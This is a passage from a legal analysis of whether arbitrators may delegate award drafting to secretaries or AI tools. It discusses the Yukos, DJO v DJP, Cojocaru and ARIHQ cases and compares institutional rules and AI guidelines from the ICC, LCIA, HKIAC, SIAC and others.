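Russia appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing among other things that the mandate would become meaningless if an assistant could write a whole award and the arbitrators' signatures were the only proof that they had decided. Vlas replied in April 2021 that signatures can show which arbitrators made an award, but do not by themselves prove that they performed their mandate personally. He said a court should find a breach if, for instance, the tribunal had "blindly adopted" the secretary's text or the secretary had taken an unacceptable part in the decision-making. The challenger must prove the breach. Vlas acknowledged that this is never easy, but thought the gravity of the accusation and the restraint that courts owe to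 arbitrators justified the difficulty.

Vlas found no generally accepted rule against secretaries drafting the substantive parts of an award, and the commentators he reviewed were divided. Pieter Sanders thought that the tribunal must give its reasons "in its own words", while others accepted a secretary's draft if the tribunal gave instructions and reviewed it carefully. Von Hombracht-Brinkman would allow a secretary to draft the award only if the tribunal includes no lawyers. Non-lawyers are the least able to check a lawyer's draft, as *Sacheri* showed, so her condition makes sense only if the aim is to get a competently written award.

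In November 2021 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) rejected the complaints about Valasek without giving reasons. Dutch law allows this when an appeal raises no question that matters for the unity or development of the law. The Supreme Court therefore upheld the outcome without expressly endorsing the Court of Appeal's test.

The Supreme Court did quash the 2020 judgment on a separate point. It held that the Court of Appeal should have considered, in these proceedings, Russia's claim that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that claim in 2024, and the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. Wilts (2025) explains in *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* that Russia had raised the fraud argument too late. By the time of that ruling, Russia owed more than US$65 billion with interest,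 according to *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), an analysis by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

### Can arbitrators adopt someone else's text?

The court's idea that arbitrators can take responsibility for a draft covers two different situations. In the damages chapter, for example, the tribunal cut more than US$22 billion from the lost dividends that the shareholders' expert had calculated. If the arbitrators agreed on the cut and the reasons for it before Valasek wrote them up, his authorship is not a problem, because they had already decided. If Valasek proposed the cut in a draft before any of them had a view, they could make it their own decision only by going back to the expert reports and judging the cut for themselves.

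Arbitrators can therefore remedy the fact that someone else wrote a draft by adopting it, but only if they make a real decision in doing so. A lack of amendments doesn't prove whether they did. They may leave a draft unchanged because it says exactly what they had decided, or because they barely read it.

The table applies the seven tasks to the case, using "kept" as before.

| Task | Russia's complaint | Result |
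|---|---|---|
| Know the record | Valasek analysed the evidence for the tribunal | Kept, with help in sorting and summarising |
| Frame the issues | Valasek drafted the chapters that set out the issues | Kept, though the courts did not examine it separately |
| Weigh the evidence | His hours were too long for administrative work | Kept |
| Choose the outcome | He took part in the deliberations | Kept |
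| Form the reasons | He wrote much of three decisive chapters | Shared, on the court's assumption, then adopted |
| Check the sources | No separate complaint | The arbitrators' duty, with no proof that they neglected it |
| Sign and answer for the result | Signatures alone prove too little | Kept |

The entries for weighing the evidence and choosing the outcome rest almost entirely on the burden of proof. The Dutch courts found that Russia had not shown that someone other than the arbitrators did these tasks. They made no finding on how, or how well, the arbitrators did them.

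The tribunal's working papers could have provided better evidence. A complete draft of the liability chapter, dated before the arbitrators first discussed liability, would have shown that Valasek's text came first. That would have supported an argument that he influenced the arbitrators, but it would not have proved that they adopted his text blindly. To prove that, Russia would have needed something like records showing that the arbitrators approved a long chapter within an hour of receiving it, or emails in which they accepted Valasek's recommendation without discussing it. Comparing his drafts with the final text would also have been more useful than a stylistic study of the final text alone, because it would have shown what the arbitrators changed. Similarly, proof that a chatbot had written an award would not establish that the arbitrators adopted its text blindly.

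The tribunal could have supplied some of this without revealing what the arbitrators said to each other. Puertas and Álvarez, who otherwise consider the judgment sound, see no compelling reason why the secrecy of deliberations should prevent a tribunal from describing a secretary's work to the parties in general terms. Russia could not have learned from such a description who chose the outcome. But if the tribunal had given the parties one in 2005, and again when Valasek's hours began to climb, Russia could have objected while the arbitrators could still change how they worked.

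## DJO v DJP: an award copied from earlier awards

Unlike Russia, DJO, a company that runs freight-only railway lines in India, had access to the text from which the tribunal had built its award. In November 2023 a tribunal sitting under Singapore law held DJO liable to a consortium of contractors for a rise in labour costs. DJO had already fought two other arbitrations over the same rise, so it could compare the new award with the two earlier ones. It counted 278 copied paragraphs out of 451. The consortium disputed that figure but accepted that at least 212 had been copied.

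Judge Simon Thorley set the award aside in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*DJO v DJP and others*, 2024), and three judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld his decision (*DJP and others v DJO*, 2025). According to *Copying of Awards from Parallel Arbitrations*, a note by Rajah & Tann Asia, the law firm that represented the consortium on appeal, this appears to be the first ruling of its kind in the Commonwealth.

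### Three cases about one wage rise

In January 2017 India's labour ministry raised the minimum wage, and DJO's contractors wanted DJO to bear the extra cost. Their contracts had one clause that adjusted the price for changes in legislation and another that used a formula to adjust it for changes in costs. The contractors relied on the legislation clause, and DJO answered that the formula already dealt with wages.

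Two consortiums brought their claims in New Delhi, and a third, led by a Japanese company, brought its claim in Singapore. Dipak Misra, a former Chief Justice of India, presided over all three tribunals. The other two arbitrators in the Singapore case were also retired chief justices, but neither had sat in the Delhi cases.

The Delhi consortiums had brought up the wage rise with DJO within about eight months. The Singapore consortium waited more than three years and meanwhile sent some forty monthly bills that did not mention it. Because of this, DJO could argue, as it had not in Delhi, that the claim was too late under the Indian limitation statute and that the consortium had waived it. DJO also extended its earlier argument about the contracts' requirement to give notice of a claim within 28 days, adding that the consortium had failed to keep proper records of its extra costs.

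### What the tribunal carried over

The tribunal used the Delhi awards as templates and adjusted them. It wrote new passages on limitation and waiver, but placed most of them between copied ones. The table shows some of what went wrong.

| What the tribunal carried over | What the Singapore case required |
|---|---|
| Six arguments from a Delhi case, almost word for word, under the name of a lawyer in the Singapore case | The arguments that counsel had made in Singapore |
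| Criticism of a calculation by DJO | Nothing, because DJO had submitted no such calculation |
| The price formula from a Delhi contract, with labour ministry data | The formula in the parties' own contract, with Reserve Bank of India data |
| Sections of India's arbitration statute on interest and costs | Singapore law, because Singapore was the legal seat |
| DJO's argument about late notice as it stood in Delhi | The same argument with the new point about records |

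Indian law governed the contract in all three cases, so the tribunal applied the right law to the main dispute. Its mistake was about the law of the seat, which governs the arbitration.

Someone had tried to adapt the text. In one passage the tribunal left out several precedents from the Delhi version, possibly because nobody had cited them in Singapore. Elsewhere it kept them, and the award cited about 60 authorities that neither side had raised. The International Chamber of Commerce, which administered the case, scrutinised and approved the award.

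### Why the award fell

DJO called the copying plagiarism. Thorley thought this missed the point, since the tribunal was hiding nothing and only wanted to save work. He held that copying does not in itself invalidate an award, and that a court must look at the nature, extent and effect of the copying. The Court of Appeal also said it was not suggesting bad faith.

No one suggested that a secretary or a machine had written the award, and the copied passages came from awards that Misra had helped to make. The consortium was therefore in a stronger position on authorship than the Yukos shareholders. But DJO complained that Misra had made up his mind in other cases. Singapore's arbitration statute adds a breach of natural justice to the Model Law's grounds for setting aside an award, and both courts decided the case on that ground.

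Natural justice forbids an arbitrator from prejudging a dispute. The test is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would reasonably suspect that the arbitrator had a closed mind. This test is much easier to meet than the one Russia faced in the Netherlands, which required proof of delegation. DJO could make its case from the text of the awards, without evidence of what the arbitrators had said to each other.

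Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, who wrote for the Court of Appeal, began with the tribunal's duty to consider the matter afresh. This duty mattered more because the case had two new arbitrators, new lawyers on one side and some new arguments. The tribunal gave the impression of anchoring on conclusions Misra had already reached, because it started from the Delhi awards. Menon took the idea of anchoring from an English family court judgment rather than from psychologists' experiments, but he only had to decide what an observer would suspect.

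Other features of the award strengthened the suspicion. On every issue that the three cases shared, the tribunal reached the same conclusion as the earlier awards, often in the same words, although DJO had changed its arguments. The errors suggested that the tribunal had not noticed how the cases differed. Menon also asked how the parties and the co-arbitrators would have reacted if Misra had announced at the outset that he would draw on earlier decisions that he alone on the tribunal had taken part in.

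The court accepted that there is nothing inherently wrong with an arbitrator answering the same question the same way again. Arbitrators usually do, and consistency is a virtue. The court contrasted *DJO v DJP* with *CNQ v CNR*, an earlier Singapore case in which one arbitrator heard two disputes between the same parties. That arbitrator let the parties argue about the first award before he wrote the second, and explained where the cases were alike and where they differed.

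Misra could hardly have done the same. The Delhi awards came out after the Singapore hearings had ended, and they were confidential. Thorley called Misra's position "invidious", and neither party had objected to his appointment. Unless everyone concerned gave him permission to use the earlier awards, the safe course was to write the new one without them.

The court found a second breach because the tribunal used material that the parties had no chance to address. An arbitrator who thinks of a point that neither side has raised should put it to them. Here the tribunal relied on many arguments and authorities from outside the case, and two of the three companies in the consortium had not taken part in the Delhi cases.

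### The other two arbitrators

Misra's colleagues had no direct access to the Delhi record. The court held that this undermined the equality parties expect among arbitrators. Arbitrators may differ in experience and background, but they should all have the same access to the material used to decide the case. Otherwise, a co-arbitrator who reads the chairman's draft cannot tell where an argument came from or test it against the original evidence.

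The court did not know whether Misra had told his colleagues about the templates, but held that it made no difference, because one member who appears biased taints the whole tribunal. It added that if they did not know, it was hard to see how they could have compared the draft carefully with the contract and the parties' submissions and still missed some of the errors. In *P v Q*, Popplewell ruled that co-arbitrators need not police the chairman. That ruling protects them from removal, but it does not protect an award that the chairman has compromised.

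### Did the errors change anything?

The consortium argued that the errors were harmless because the uncited authorities stated settled law, Singapore law would have produced the same interest and costs, and the wrong formula did not affect the result. It also pointed to 169 newly written paragraphs as proof that the tribunal had thought about the case.

Menon replied that DJO relied on the errors together as evidence of an unfair process, not as separate complaints. An isolated error might have justified sending one issue back to the tribunal. But the fault affected the whole award, so the court upheld the decision to set it aside.

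This explains convincingly what the errors proved, but is less convincing on whether they could have changed the decision. The court accepted that a challenger must show prejudice, which in Singapore means that a fair process could reasonably have produced a different decision. It did not identify a finding that might have changed. Perhaps it could not have done so without starting to judge the merits, which Thorley had expressly refused to do. DJO's new argument about records is the most likely to have changed a finding, since there is little sign that the tribunal considered it.

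### A judgment copied from one side's lawyers

Eleven years before Thorley's ruling, Canada's highest court upheld a judge who had copied a far larger share of a decision. Eric Cojocaru suffered brain damage during his birth at a British Columbia hospital. After a 30-day trial, Justice Joel Groves found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors negligent and awarded about $4 million. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that Groves took 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions, without attribution. He wrote 40 himself and mixed his own words with theirs in the other seven.

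The province's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, but all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that order in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin reasoned that nobody expects a judge to be original, so the lack of attribution did not matter. Copying matters only if it shows that the reasons "do not reflect the judge's thinking" (quoted in Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself*, 2013). Courts presume that judges have done their duty, and a challenger needs strong evidence to persuade a reasonable person otherwise.

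Groves had rejected some of the plaintiffs' key submissions and changed the damages they asked for. *Decision-writing based on submissions from parties* (2013) notes that he had also accepted some of the defendants' arguments. McLachlin took this as proof that he had considered the issues independently. It is good evidence that he did so on the points where he departed from the plaintiffs' submissions, but weaker evidence for the hundreds of paragraphs where he followed them.

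Other judges have been less forgiving. In *University of Alberta v Chang* (2012), Alberta's Court of Appeal ordered a rehearing after a judge had assembled rulings from the parties' arguments, according to ABlawg, the University of Calgary law faculty's blog. In England, Sir Stephen Sedley wrote in *Crinion v IG Markets*, decided the same month as *Cojocaru*, that technology had made such copying "seductively easy". He called it unacceptable because a judgment should explain to the losers why they lost, and a winner's submissions are not written for that purpose. In Canadian Lawyer's *Licence to copy?*, the Toronto lawyer James Morton predicted that *Cojocaru* would lead to much more cutting and pasting.

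### What separates the two results

The amount of copying does not explain why the judgment survived and the award did not. Groves copied about 87% of the paragraphs in his judgment, while the Singapore tribunal copied an admitted 47% of those in its award.

The source of the copied text matters more. Groves copied from submissions about the case in front of him, which the defendants had seen and could answer. A lawyer's closing argument is a worse model for a judgment than another tribunal's award in one respect, because it is slanted, but it is about the right contract or patient. The Singapore tribunal copied from awards about other contracts, which contained answers to arguments that DJO was no longer making in the same form.

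Groves also visibly disagreed with his source. The Singapore tribunal followed its source on every shared issue.

Another difference, which Menon stressed, is that a court's judgment can be appealed on the merits. After dealing with the copying, the Supreme Court of Canada examined the merits and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. Only one obstetrician remained liable, because she had not properly explained the risks of the birth to the mother. An arbitral award with the same mistakes would normally have stood, so courts have reason to be stricter about how arbitrators reach their decisions.

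Part of the gap may come from differences between countries, since Singapore's courts have also been strict with judges who copy. In *Yap Ah Lai*, a judge sentenced two offenders in identical terms despite material differences between their cases, and the appeal court considered one sentence afresh and reduced it. In *Lim Chee Huat*, a judge copied one side's submissions down to a typing error. The appeal court gave his decision no deference but reached the same outcome after reviewing the evidence itself.

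### Starting from another dispute's answer

Of the seven tasks, the tribunal most clearly failed to check the sources, since it quoted the wrong contract and applied the wrong statute. It also failed to form its own reasons on much of the case. It knew the record poorly, discussing a calculation that did not exist, and it left DJO's new argument out when it framed the notice issue. It is less certain whether the arbitrators weighed the evidence and chose the outcome themselves. The courts found grounds for suspicion, which was enough to set the award aside, but did not find that Misra had closed his mind. All three arbitrators were answerable for the award, although two may not have known where its reasoning came from.

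Templates are not improper in themselves. The Court of Appeal accepted that an arbitrator may be able to copy undisputed facts from a related award if they are relevant. A standard account of the procedure is also harmless because it decides nothing. Using a template becomes risky when it already contains the issues and their answers.

Suppose the turbine arbitrator decided another late-delivery case last year, in which the supplier lost because it gave notice too late. The arbitrator asks an AI tool to adapt that award to the new dispute. The tool may replace every name, date and clause correctly and still produce an award about notice, when the parties mainly disagree about who caused the delay. To avoid this, the arbitrator would have to list the issues from the parties' submissions before opening the old award. A draft prepared only from the turbine file would not have this fault, though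 it could still anchor an arbitrator who had not yet formed a view.

DJO could prove its case because the tribunal adapted the old awards badly and DJO had copies of them. A tool that adapted them well would have removed most of the errors the courts relied on, and a party that had not taken part in the Delhi cases would probably never have discovered the copying.

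## What arbitral institutions let secretaries and AI tools do

The parties in *P v Q*, *Total Support Management* and the Yukos cases learned what the secretary had done mainly from bills, when most of the work was over. Arbitral institutions try to prevent such disputes by settling beforehand what a secretary may do and what the tribunal must tell the parties. When parties choose an institution, its rules become part of their agreement, so if the tribunal breaks those rules, the loser can argue that the procedure was not the one the parties had agreed. But institutions often put only the basic prohibition in their rules and leave the details to notes and guidelines, which have less legal force.

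### The secretary's job

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) rules that took effect on 1 June 2026 are its first to have a separate article on secretaries. Article 44, which Aceris Law's *Key Changes in the 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules* (2026) quotes in full, lets a tribunal appoint a secretary to work under its direction and control, "without delegating its decision-making authority". In *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* (2026), Salomon, the president of the ICC's Court, describes the article as incorporating existing practice.

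The details are in a note to parties and tribunals that the ICC (2026) issued on the same day. It allows a secretary to:

- research the law;
- attend hearings and deliberations and take notes;
- draft procedural orders;
- draft the factual portions of an award, such as the chronology and the summary of each side's position; and
- check citations and calculations.

The arbitrators must review the drafts themselves. Reasons are not on the list.

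The ICC classes all of these as "organisational and administrative tasks", which stretches the term. In the turbine dispute, a chronology could give the supplier's late shipments a full page and the buyer's changes to the specifications two lines. It would contain no finding, but an arbitrator who relied on it would already be inclined to blame the supplier.

The note's main prohibition is clear: "Under no circumstances may the arbitral tribunal delegate its decision-making functions". The next sentence is ambiguous, because it provides that a secretary's notes and memoranda do not release the tribunal from its duty "to personally review the file and/or draft itself" any decision. Read with "and", it requires arbitrators to write their own decisions and rules out a secretary's first draft of the reasons, whereas "or" may let an arbitrator who has studied the file accept such a draft. The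 task list does not include reasons, which favours the stricter reading. The Hague Court of Appeal left tribunals free to use an assistant for drafting unless the parties had agreed on limits, so a party to an ICC case could argue in court that the note sets such a limit, though the tribunal would answer that the note is only guidance.

The rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA, 2020) do not list the tasks a secretary may perform. Article 14A forbids the tribunal from delegating its decision-making, in almost the same words as the ICC's note. Within that limit, the parties decide what the secretary will do, and they must also agree on the person and any hourly rate. The tribunal must ask them again if it later wants to add a task.

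This approach dates from October 2017, a few months after *P v Q*, when the LCIA (2017) changed its notes for arbitrators to emphasise "communication and consent". Mondaq's *LCIA updates guidance on use of tribunal secretaries* treats the change as a response to the judgment. The notes gave examples of tasks a tribunal might propose, including preparing summaries, attending deliberations and writing first drafts of awards. With the parties' agreement, an LCIA secretary could therefore do what Milo did for Reynolds, which would go beyond the ICC's list of tasks for its secretaries.

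The Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre (HKIAC) has had guidelines since 2014 that let a secretary summarise case law, write memoranda on the parties' submissions and evidence, attend deliberations and draft the "non-substantive parts" of awards, according to *Tribunal secretaries* (Singh, Chandran and colleagues, 2016). HKIAC also hires out its own staff as secretaries and assigns a different employee to manage the case, whereas the ICC bars its staff from serving as secretaries.

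The rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) likewise reserve decisions for the arbitrators. Under Rule 24 (SIAC, 2025), the tribunal sets the secretary's terms of appointment after considering the parties' views, and SIAC's president makes the final decision on any challenge to the secretary.

The 2014 guide from Young ICCA, the younger practitioners' group of the International Council for Commercial Arbitration, is the most permissive of the well-known texts. It allows a secretary to go beyond administrative work and draft "appropriate parts of the award". It leaves the arbitrators to judge which parts are appropriate, so it would not have settled the argument over the three Yukos chapters.

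Other institutions set different limits on what secretaries may do. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Australian Centre for International Commercial Arbitration's Guideline*, the Australian centre allowed secretaries in 2017 to research factual and legal issues, while the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce confined them to "organizational, clerical and administrative functions". The American Arbitration Association's international division, the ICDR (2022), recommends secretaries mainly for complex cases and keeps decision-making authority "in all cases reserved for arbitrators". Chambers' *The CEPANI 2026 Arbitration Rules* reports that the Belgian arbitration centre CEPANI requires the tribunal to review the file, the procedural documents and the awards personally, even if it has a secretary.

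All of these institutions forbid a secretary to decide. They disagree about reasons, where a secretary's draft is most likely to influence the decision.

### Consent or consultation

In 2016, Singh and colleagues listed the ICC, SIAC and the LCIA among the institutions that required every party's approval of a secretary. They contrasted these with HKIAC, where the tribunal proposed a secretary, heard objections and then decided, without having to give reasons.

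SIAC and the ICC have since moved towards the Hong Kong model. Clifford Chance's *SIAC releases the SIAC Rules 2025* (2024) explains that SIAC stopped requiring the parties' agreement so that a tribunal can appoint a secretary even when the respondent takes no part in the case. The ICC now tells tribunals to consult the parties and send them the candidate's CV and a signed statement of independence. Pinsent Masons' *How the ICC's 2026 rules formalise tribunal secretary role* interprets the new ICC rules as giving each party a veto, but neither Article 44 nor the note provides for one.

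A rule requiring the parties' consent to a secretary can still work when the respondent is absent. The LCIA treats a party as having agreed if it does not object within a reasonable time set by the tribunal. The advantage of requiring only consultation is that a party who wants to slow the case down cannot block the appointment.

Users of arbitration seem to want tribunals to obtain the parties' consent to secretaries. Singh and colleagues report that in surveys by ICCA in 2012 and 2013 and by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner in 2015, 76–77% of participants thought tribunals should obtain consent both to having a secretary and to the particular person. In another 2015 survey, 68% of 763 respondents thought the use of secretaries needed regulation. These surveys are old, but the ICC and SIAC moved away from consent for practical reasons, not because opinion had changed.

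The rules on pay affect how easily the parties can see how much work a secretary did. The ICC requires arbitrators to pay the secretary out of their own fees and allows them to claim only expenses from the parties. This protects the parties from paying twice and discourages arbitrators from delegating more work than necessary. But it also means the parties receive no bill for the secretary's hours, which were the main evidence in all three cases mentioned above. Under the LCIA rules, the secretary's fees form part of the costs of the arbitration, so an unusually large amount of work is easier to notice.

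### Guidelines for AI

The 2026 ICC rules do not mention AI. Guidance on AI comes mostly from professional bodies and smaller institutions, and most of it binds a tribunal only if the parties or the arbitrators adopt it.

The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center, a non-profit organisation that promotes arbitration of technology disputes, published an early set of model guidelines on AI in April 2024. The sixth guideline forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their personal mandate" to an AI tool. The Young ICCA guide uses nearly the same words about secretaries. The Center's guideline lets arbitrators use AI tools, but not to replace their independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence.

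Under the seventh guideline, arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. If the tool can't cite verifiable sources, the arbitrator may not assume that such sources exist. Following this guideline would have kept the unargued authorities out of the award in *DJO v DJP*.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, followed with a guideline in 2025. It is fairly positive about AI and accepts that a tool may improve the quality of a tribunal's decisions as well as its speed. But arbitrators may not give up their decision-making powers to a tool. They have to verify what it produces, and they remain responsible for the whole award however much AI contributed to it. The American Arbitration Association and its international division issued guidance for arbitrators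 in the same year, as did the Vienna International Arbitral Centre. Both also keep the decision with the arbitrators. (The American association's own AI arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human to review, is a separate service that parties must choose.)

These texts are mainly principles, and they are much less specific about which parts of an award a tool may draft than the ICC's list is for secretaries. An arbitrator who asks a tool to draft the liability section, reads the evidence and then rewrites half the draft could claim to have complied with all of these texts.

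Wolters Kluwer's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* proposes filling the gap with the ICC's provisions on secretaries. It argues that these provisions ask which task someone performs, and that the answer does not depend on whether a person or a machine performs it. It sorts the uses of AI into three tiers:

1. Mechanical uses, such as searching, translating, transcribing and checking a citation against a real database, need no disclosure.
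2. A tool may summarise the record, draft chronologies or write memoranda on the law if the arbitrator tells the parties, checks every output against its source and reviews the file personally.
3. A tool may not weigh evidence, evaluate arguments or generate reasoning that becomes the award's own, even if the parties consent.

The first two tiers differ in whether the tool writes statements that could end up in the award. One query to a modern research tool can fall into both tiers, because the tool finds a precedent and also writes a paragraph about it. The article would apply the stricter conditions to the paragraph.

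This scheme is workable and would catch most of the risky uses, but its second tier covers more of the decision than it seems to. A memorandum on whether the supplier's notice was late may contain a complete argument for one side, and the arbitrator may adopt that argument without copying its wording. The scheme also goes further than the ICC's text by barring the parties from consenting to third-tier uses. The ICC's text does not address what the parties may agree about AI.

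The table compares the two sets of rules by task. In the right-hand column, "guidelines" refers to the texts from Silicon Valley, London, New York and Vienna.

| Task | Human secretary | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organise and search the file | Allowed | Allowed; no disclosure needed under the Wolters Kluwer scheme |
| Summarise the submissions | Allowed by ICC and HKIAC; by LCIA if the parties agree | Allowed in principle if the arbitrator verifies the summary |
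| Research the law | Allowed by ICC; by LCIA if the parties agree | Allowed in principle, but the arbitrator must check the sources |
| Draft procedural parts | Allowed by ICC and HKIAC; by LCIA if the parties agree | Guidelines give principles only; Wolters Kluwer would require disclosure |
| Draft reasons | Not on the ICC list; outside HKIAC's "non-substantive parts"; possible at the LCIA by agreement | Guidelines forbid replacing the arbitrator's analysis; Wolters Kluwer would ban it |
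| Attend deliberations | Allowed by ICC and HKIAC; by LCIA if the parties agree | No settled rule; confidentiality is the main obstacle |
| Choose the outcome | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The ICC may add its own guidance. Its Commission on Arbitration and ADR has a task force on AI, and tribunals are supposed to consider the commission's work when they plan a case. The Wolters Kluwer article also mentions that the ICC scrutinises draft awards before the arbitrators sign them. This review is a weak safeguard against improper drafting, since the award in *DJO v DJP* passed it.

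### Is an AI tool like a secretary?

Comparing AI tools to secretaries works well for the drafted text itself. Either can leave the buyer's best email out of a summary or present a disputed fact as settled, and the arbitrator has to know the file well enough to notice. If a secretary with legal training may not draft part of a ruling, it would make little sense to let a tool draft it.

The comparison with secretaries is weaker where the ICC's provisions concern the person rather than the tasks. Article 44 requires a secretary to meet the same standards of independence, impartiality and confidentiality as an arbitrator and to sign a statement before starting, which software can't do. If the turbine supplier's parent company owned the firm that makes the drafting tool, someone would have to think to check, whereas a secretary with the same connection would have to disclose it. Approving a secretary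 also means approving one identifiable person, but a vendor can update an AI tool in the middle of a case, so the product the parties accepted in March may behave differently in September.

Confidentiality is easier to arrange with a human secretary than with an AI tool. Singh and colleagues note that the HKIAC guidelines place the secretary under an express duty of confidence. With an AI tool, confidentiality depends on the provider's terms. Article 12(8) of the new ICC rules, which Aceris Law quotes, requires arbitrators to keep all matters relating to the arbitration confidential, with a few exceptions. The Wolters Kluwer article does not list this provision among those that already govern AI, but an arbitrator who uploads the case file to a service that reuses it would have trouble complying.

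A secretary can also answer questions about who chose the result and what the recorded hours were for. An AI tool can explain a paragraph, but its explanation is also generated text and cannot replace a witness's memory of how the paragraph came about.

In practice, challengers have got little from this advantage. The Hague court refused to hear Valasek, and the HKIAC guidelines oblige the parties not to call a secretary as a witness in later proceedings about the arbitration. A tool may leave better evidence than a secretary does, if the arbitrator keeps the instructions and outputs. A dated record could show whether the arbitrator told the tool to draft a finding for the buyer or asked it who should win. But courts protect deliberations and might well refuse to order an arbitrator to hand over such a record, as the English court refused P.

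A draft also takes less effort to get from an AI tool than from a secretary. A secretary needs days to draft forty pages and will probably ask the arbitrator what to write. An AI tool can produce the same number of pages cheaply, in minutes, without further input from the arbitrator. The arbitrator in the turbine case can therefore have a complete draft before forming any view. Requesting such a draft from a junior colleague would have been expensive and slightly embarrassing.

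The rules for secretaries are best treated as the minimum restrictions on AI tools. A tool should not do anything that a secretary is not allowed to do. But a task that a secretary may do is not necessarily safe to give to a tool, because several of the conditions that make it acceptable depend on the secretary being a person.

### What users think of arbitrators using AI

Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case collected 2,402 questionnaires for their 2025 report, the largest recent survey of arbitration users. The most common reason respondents gave for expecting more use of AI was saving time (54%), and their most common worry was undetected errors and bias (51%). Respondents were broadly willing to let arbitrators use AI for administrative and procedural work, but many resisted its use for tasks that require judgment.

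Respondents to the same university's 2015 survey felt much the same about secretaries drafting the substantive parts of an award. The objection seems to be to delegating the arbitrator's reasoning at all, whether to a person or a machine. But arbitrators have little incentive to admit that a secretary or an AI tool drafted their reasons, so surveys probably understate how often it happens.

### Whether to tell the parties

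The guidelines agree that arbitrators must not delegate the decision, but they differ on whether arbitrators must disclose that they use AI:

- The Silicon Valley guidelines do not require disclosure as a general matter and leave it to be decided case by case.
- The Vienna centre leaves it to the arbitrator's discretion.
- The American Arbitration Association tells arbitrators to disclose generative AI when its use materially affects the process or the reasoning behind the decision.
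- The Chartered Institute encourages arbitrators to consult the parties, and advises them not to use a tool if the parties disagree about it.

The Chartered Institute's position gives a party more control over a piece of software than the ICC gives it over a human secretary.

The best argument for disclosure is that it lets the parties object while there is still time to act. They may also know things that the arbitrator does not. The buyer may have promised a customer never to put certain drawings on an outside server, or may know that the tool's maker is suing one of the buyer's subsidiaries. Consent also means little if the parties don't know what they are consenting to. Inferring agreement to an AI draft from the widespread use of AI would go much further than the court's inference in *Total Support Management*.

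The Wolters Kluwer article argues that undisclosed, unverified use of generative AI puts an award at risk, when Article 46 of the ICC rules requires tribunals to make every effort to ensure that the award is enforceable. It acknowledges that some readers will consider Article 46 boilerplate. The argument also supports verification more strongly than disclosure, because a fabricated precedent endangers an award whether or not the parties knew about the tool, and a summary that the arbitrator has checked line by line poses very little risk.

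Opponents of disclosure argue that it invites tactical challenges. A party that expects to lose could demand the arbitrator's prompts, object to each new tool and save the rest of its complaints for the court. This fear is reasonable, because the complaints about secretaries in *P v Q* and the Yukos cases both failed, but the winners still had to pay for the litigation and wait. Another problem is that search engines and word processors now contain AI, so an arbitrator who disclosed every use would tell the parties nothing useful.

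Yet those disputes are poor evidence that disclosure causes challenges, because in both cases the complaint was partly that the parties had been told too little. Secrecy did not prevent the litigation, and it made the suspicions harder to answer.

Arbitrators have had a similar fear about conflicts of interest, worrying that disclosing a minor connection to a party would look like admitting bias. Salomon explains how the 2026 ICC rules address this. Doubts about whether to disclose "shall be resolved in favour of disclosure", and a disclosure does not by itself establish a lack of independence or impartiality. An institution could adopt the same two rules for AI, so that telling the parties about a tool would not count as evidence of delegation.

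A deadline for objections would help too. Under the LCIA's rule for secretaries, a party that stays silent after proper notice is treated as having agreed. It would struggle to complain about the same task after losing, so disclosure benefits the arbitrator. The rule works only if the notice is specific, because agreement to "the use of AI tools" would not obviously cover a draft of the findings.

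Giving each party a veto is harder to justify. Making a tribunal give up a transcription tool because one side objects does not make the proceedings fairer, and the objection may be purely tactical. Consulting the parties is enough for such a tool. The LCIA's requirement that the parties agree is more appropriate for drafts of the reasons, since they chose the arbitrator largely for that part of the work. Even if they agree, the arbitrator would still have to decide the case.

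The turbine arbitrator could deal with this in the first procedural order, as the Wolters Kluwer article also suggests. The order might name the tool, state that it will transcribe the hearing and summarise the submissions, explain where the provider stores the data and give the parties fourteen days to object. It could add that the arbitrator will not ask for a draft on any disputed issue before reaching a provisional view on it, and will consult the parties before giving the tool any further task. None of this would reveal the arbitrator's deliberations. The parties could not check whether the arbitrator kept the promise about provisional views, but with the promise in writing, the arbitrator would at least know if they were breaking it.

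## ARIHQ v Santé Québec: the first reported award set aside for delegation to AI

The losing side in the ARIHQ case looked up the footnotes in the arbitrator's award and found signs that he had used AI. None of the sources he cited to support his own legal analysis existed. On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set the award aside, although he thought Quebec law could support its result.

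### A notice sent too late

Centre de Santé Osman provides housing and care for adults on behalf of a Montreal health authority, now part of Santé Québec. It signed its contracts in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman claimed about C$1.225 million for the time in between, when it had places available but was not paid. Its contracts incorporated a national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that negotiates for such homes. Under that agreement, Osman or ARIHQ had to give the authority written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. Only a written agreement between the authority and ARIHQ could extend the deadline.

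The authority gave its final refusal to pay on 3 November 2021. ARIHQ sent its notice on 1 August 2024, two and a half years too late if the 90 days ran from that refusal. The case went to a sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, one of ten listed in the agreement. The authority asked him to dismiss the claim as late. He heard both sides for half a day on 7 July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August, without deciding whether the authority owed Osman the money.

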